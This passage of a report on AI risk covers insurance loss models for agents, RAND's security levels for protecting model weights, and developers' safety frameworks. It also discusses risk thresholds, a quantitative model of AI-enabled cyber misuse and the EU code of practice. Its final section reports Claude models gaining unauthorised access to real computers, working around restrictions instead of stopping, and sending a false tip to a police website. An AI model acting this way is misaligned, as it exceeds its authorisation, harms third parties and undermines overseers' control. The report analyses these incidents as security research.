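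Researchers who build loss models for agents therefore use data from other sources. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) uses cyber insurance claims, public loss records and accounts of software failures to gauge how large losses could be, but treats none of them as direct evidence of how often agents will cause claims. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) notes that databases of software flaws don't track how often AI systems fail in ways such as making things up.

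*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to providing an incident frequency. The report, whose contributors include insurers and AI researchers, compares an index of AI incidents with an index of use. From 2023 to 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year while use grew about 4.5-fold each year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the two years. Trout and colleagues warn that the data are noisy and that the incident index combines very different events. To estimate its own number of incidents, a firm would also have to multiply this rate by its own use, which may be growing faster than the rate is falling.

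They also see signs that the worst incidents are becoming more serious, and argue that insurers cannot rely on past losses alone. The length of task that an agent can complete alone has been doubling about every four months, or eightfold in a year, so last year's claims involve much less capable agents. They recommend that insurers base prices partly on tests of each customer's agent, combined with how much the customer uses it. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in a market for such policies. The proposal would keep estimates up to date, but where the tests measure how often attacks succeed, insurers would still have to estimate how often attacks occur.

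A firm can gather some evidence on that from its own agent, because attempts are more common than losses. The purchasing agent's defence breaks even if planted files arrive three times a year. At that rate, the chance of seeing none in a year would be only 5%, so a year of clean records would be a fairly good reason not to buy the defence, provided the firm can spot the attempts. If it detected only half of them, the chance of a clean year would be 22%, and the attempts it missed would probably include the most skilful.

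## Security controls at the developers of frontier models

A firm can count the planted files that reach its purchasing agent, but the developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models at any time, have almost no record of the losses they most want to prevent. One of their main worries is theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A thief can run the stolen model on other computers and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take the copy back. If the model then helps someone build a biological weapon, most of the loss falls on people who had no part in securing the model.

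Suppose a control costs $100 million a year. If a theft would cause $10 billion of harm, the control is worth buying if it lowers the yearly chance of theft by at least one percentage point. If a theft would cause $1 trillion of harm, 0.01 percentage points is enough. Experts could easily disagree about the harm by a factor of 100, and no developer has enough experience to measure either reduction. Developers have instead mostly used rules that require a stated level of protection for a model with a stated capability.

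### RAND's five security levels

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at RAND described 38 ways to steal weights. They defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attacker that each should probably stop:

| Level | Attacker | Approximate budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional making an opportunistic attempt | Up to $10,000 |
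| SL3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading hacking organisation, such as a state agency, on a standard operation | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | One of the most capable states, on a top-priority operation | Up to $1 billion |

To choose a level, a developer has to judge which attackers want the weights badly enough to spend these sums, but it doesn't have to estimate how often each will try. A developer that installs all the controls RAND suggested for a level still can't be sure of stopping the attacker, because it can't commission a realistic billion-dollar attack on itself. In 2024 RAND thought SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies.

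### Capability triggers

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework matches model capabilities to RAND's security levels. Its 2025 versions recommend security roughly in line with SL2 for models that could give substantial help with weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds. A model with "High" capability in an area such as biology or cybersecurity requires a listed set of security controls. OpenAI had not yet worked out adequate controls for "Critical" capability, and said it would halt development of such a model until it had.

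Anthropic once committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept risks "below acceptable levels" (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, 2025). Models with certain capabilities had to meet a standard called ASL-3, and in October 2024 Anthropic published the security controls it planned for that standard. Employees would need a hardware authentication device, a stated reason and approval to access model weights, and their access would be temporary. Anthropic would also plant fake weights to expose intruders.

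In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security must stop. It reasoned that large numbers of people were more likely to get an unguarded model through a jailbreak that defeats its safeguards in general than through theft. Anthropic could judge which was more likely without estimating the probability of either.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The main security measures are:

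| Capability or use | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helps people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replaces the rare experts needed to develop new ones | Extend protections at least as strong to more uses | Security roughly in line with SL4 |
| Could sabotage high-stakes work if misaligned | Report on capabilities, behaviour and monitoring | Restrict, review and monitor what models do internally |
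| Automates or dramatically accelerates AI research | Pursue ambitious security research, and log and analyse all critical development work | Roughly SL4, plus controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

Anthropic says it cannot commit to the last column unilaterally. It argues that if it paused while less careful developers carried on, they would set the pace and it would lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. This argument may be right, but the trigger is now much weaker. Under the old design, Anthropic could not go ahead with a model that crossed a threshold unless the required safeguards were in place. Now it commits to delay only in limited cases, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors, although it says it may also pause in others.

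Anthropic also stopped listing the controls that future capabilities will require, because it found such lists "overly rigid". It now prefers that a developer make a strong argument that its systems are safe from particular attackers. This lets developers adopt better controls, but an auditor can check a list far more easily than an argument. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good assessment, and thinks third parties should eventually decide which arguments are adequate.

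The triggers require estimates. One way to cross the AI research threshold is for AI to progress twice as fast as it would have without significant AI contributions to research. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective computing power, twice the progress in the same time means an 81-fold gain. Anthropic must also find it plausible that automation caused much of the acceleration. It revised this definition in April and July 2026, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

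On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, it had said that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Acting on a forecast makes sense, because a developer that waits for a model to meet the threshold may have too little time to build the protection. But a trigger that depends on a forecast loses some of its advantage over a risk estimate.

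At the end of November, Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks to its next model. The Associated Press's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) describes a delay to training, while CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes a delay to release. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", which leaves him to decide how much progress is enough.

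### Starting from a tolerable level of risk

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung propose deciding first how much risk is too much. A threshold might be that an AI system must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. The developer would then work out which capabilities would push the risk past that limit and use them as triggers.

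For example, suppose a government will tolerate a 1 in 10,000 chance a year that someone steals a model and causes a catastrophe with it. A developer believes that thieves have a 2% chance a year of success against SL3 security and a 0.2% chance against SL4. SL3 is then enough as long as a thief who had the model would have less than a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, since 2% of 0.5% is 1 in 10,000. The trigger for SL4 is therefore any capability that would raise the thief's chance to 0.5%, and SL4 is enough up to 5%.

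Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds because they concern the harm itself. In the example, anyone who thinks SL4 comes too late can say whether they object to the tolerated risk, the chance of theft or the chance of misuse. If the developer gives only a capability threshold, they can't tell which of these it had in mind.

The weakness of this calculation is that it depends on uncertain estimates. If thieves actually have a 20% chance of defeating SL3, the developer needs SL4 at a misuse chance of 0.05%, perhaps several models earlier. Koessler and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet estimate such risks reliably. They therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, but rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. A developer that chose the tolerable level of risk alone would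 be accepting a risk on behalf of everyone else, and Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate people to choose it. They would give risk estimates a more direct role if the estimates improved.

### A model of losses from AI misuse

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, published in December 2025, is an attempt to produce the missing estimates. Its researchers, eight of whom work at the nonprofit SaferAI, criticise capability triggers because a developer that never measures risk cannot know how much its safeguards reduce it. Their method has six steps:

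1. Choose representative scenarios. They chose nine, from amateur invoice fraud to espionage by a leading state.
2. Divide each into the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and damage per successful attack.
3. Estimate these factors for a world where AI gives attackers no significant help.
4. Choose tests that indicate what an AI model can do. They used one set of hacking puzzles and one of real software flaws.
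5. Estimate how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could complete tasks of a given difficulty.
6. Combine the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation.

For ransomware attacks on smaller firms, the third step gives 10 criminal groups that each make 200 attempts a year. Each attempt has a 6.4% chance of success, and each success causes about $0.8 million of damage. The estimated loss without AI is therefore about $102 million a year.

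To reach the figure of 10 groups, the researchers assumed that 700 criminals or gangs work with ransomware suppliers and that about 200 of these are groups of the right size. They then assumed that 40% of those groups target smaller firms, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those break in through software flaws. Their 90% range for the result is 1 to 40 groups. With the other factors fixed, the yearly loss varies across that range from about $10 million to $410 million.

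Human experts estimated the effect of AI only in the ransomware scenario. For the other eight, the researchers prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different security experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values. The researchers also had the model estimate the ransomware scenario. Its probabilities were on average within 6% of the human experts', but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These differences compound because the factors are multiplied together, so the human estimates gave a much larger increase in total losses than the model's, in some cases more than ten times as large.

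With AI at the level of October 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in amateur fraud. They were higher still for an AI model that could complete every task in the tests. No single factor explained the increases.

Losses fell in the other two scenarios, ransomware attacks on large firms and espionage by a leading state. The language model's explanation was that AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But its ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which lowers the average by removing the largest values, so some of the fall is probably an artefact of the method. This is a serious problem when choosing security for model weights, because state espionage is the scenario closest to the theft that SL4 and SL5 should prevent.

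The researchers warn against basing decisions directly on the numbers without further validation, though they think the results can help rank risks. They did not model defenders' responses or separately estimate extreme losses, and they assumed that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI. They suggest that later risk models multiply the harm by the probability that attackers get such access, which weight security and safeguards are meant to reduce. Until someone estimates that probability with and without a control, a developer can't use the risk model to decide whether the control is worth its price.

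Anthropic announced in February 2026 that its new Risk Reports would "quantify risk", but its *Risk Report* (2026) for August makes its main claims in words such as "low" and "very unlikely". One reader may take "very unlikely" to mean 5% and another 0.1%, a difference that could decide whether a catastrophic risk is tolerable.

### The European code of practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary code that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. It combines a security goal with a list of measures. Under its safety and security chapter, the developer of a model that could pose large-scale risks first sets the goal by naming the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders and non-state outsiders, and the developer must consider its models' current and expected capabilities.

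The developer then adopts the measures in an appendix. They include keeping a register of every device that stores the weights, encrypting the weights, limiting and monitoring access, guarding against insiders and having outsiders test the defences. The developer may replace most of these measures with others that achieve the same objective, and may phase measures in as its models become more capable.

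An auditor can check a developer's controls against the list, and the developer must do more if the list isn't enough to meet the goal. Neither the list nor the goal requires an estimate of how often thieves will try. The minimum goal resembles SL3, so the hardest decision, whether to prepare for attacks by a determined state, still depends on the developer's judgement of which attackers to expect. The code also requires developers to define levels of risk by what a model can do, and lets them add risk estimates. This is close to what Koessler and colleagues recommend for now.

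### Suspending internet access in October 2026

Developers also have to protect other people's systems from their models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computers during security tests. Anthropic had turned off some safeguards for the tests, and a misconfigured test environment had connected the models to the internet. The company blamed poor operational security and the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

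In October 2026, Anthropic reported further unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had usually worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case, according to Fortune, a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

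A loss estimate based on these incidents might have made the suspension look unjustified. If there were 20 such actions a year and each cost the website's owner $500, the expected loss would be $10,000 a year, almost certainly less than the cost of disrupting a large testing programme. But although the police site marked the false tip as spam, another tip might have sent officers to somebody's home. If one action every ten years caused $10 million of harm, it would add $1 million a year to the estimate, and there is no evidence in the record to show whether that figure is too high or too low.

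Anthropic didn't need the number to act. It knew that the models could get around its restrictions, that it had not prevented this, and that it could restore access later. Minimax regret would also favour a suspension that prevented the harm, if the worst plausible harm was more than twice the loss from the suspension. Anthropic could have stopped the actions for the same reason that a firm removes one of an agent's abilities under the Rule of Two.

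An estimate would be more useful for deciding when to restore access, because the suspension also carries a safety risk. Tests without the live internet may reveal less about how a model behaves on it. Anthropic could compare full access with simulated websites, a list of approved sites, or permission to read pages but not submit anything. If 10,000 trial runs under one of these arrangements produced no unauthorised action, Anthropic could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 3 in 10,000. At 100,000 runs a month, that rate would still allow up to about 30 unauthorised actions. Whether 30 is acceptable depends on what the model can reach, so Anthropic would still need a rule about which sites are off limits.
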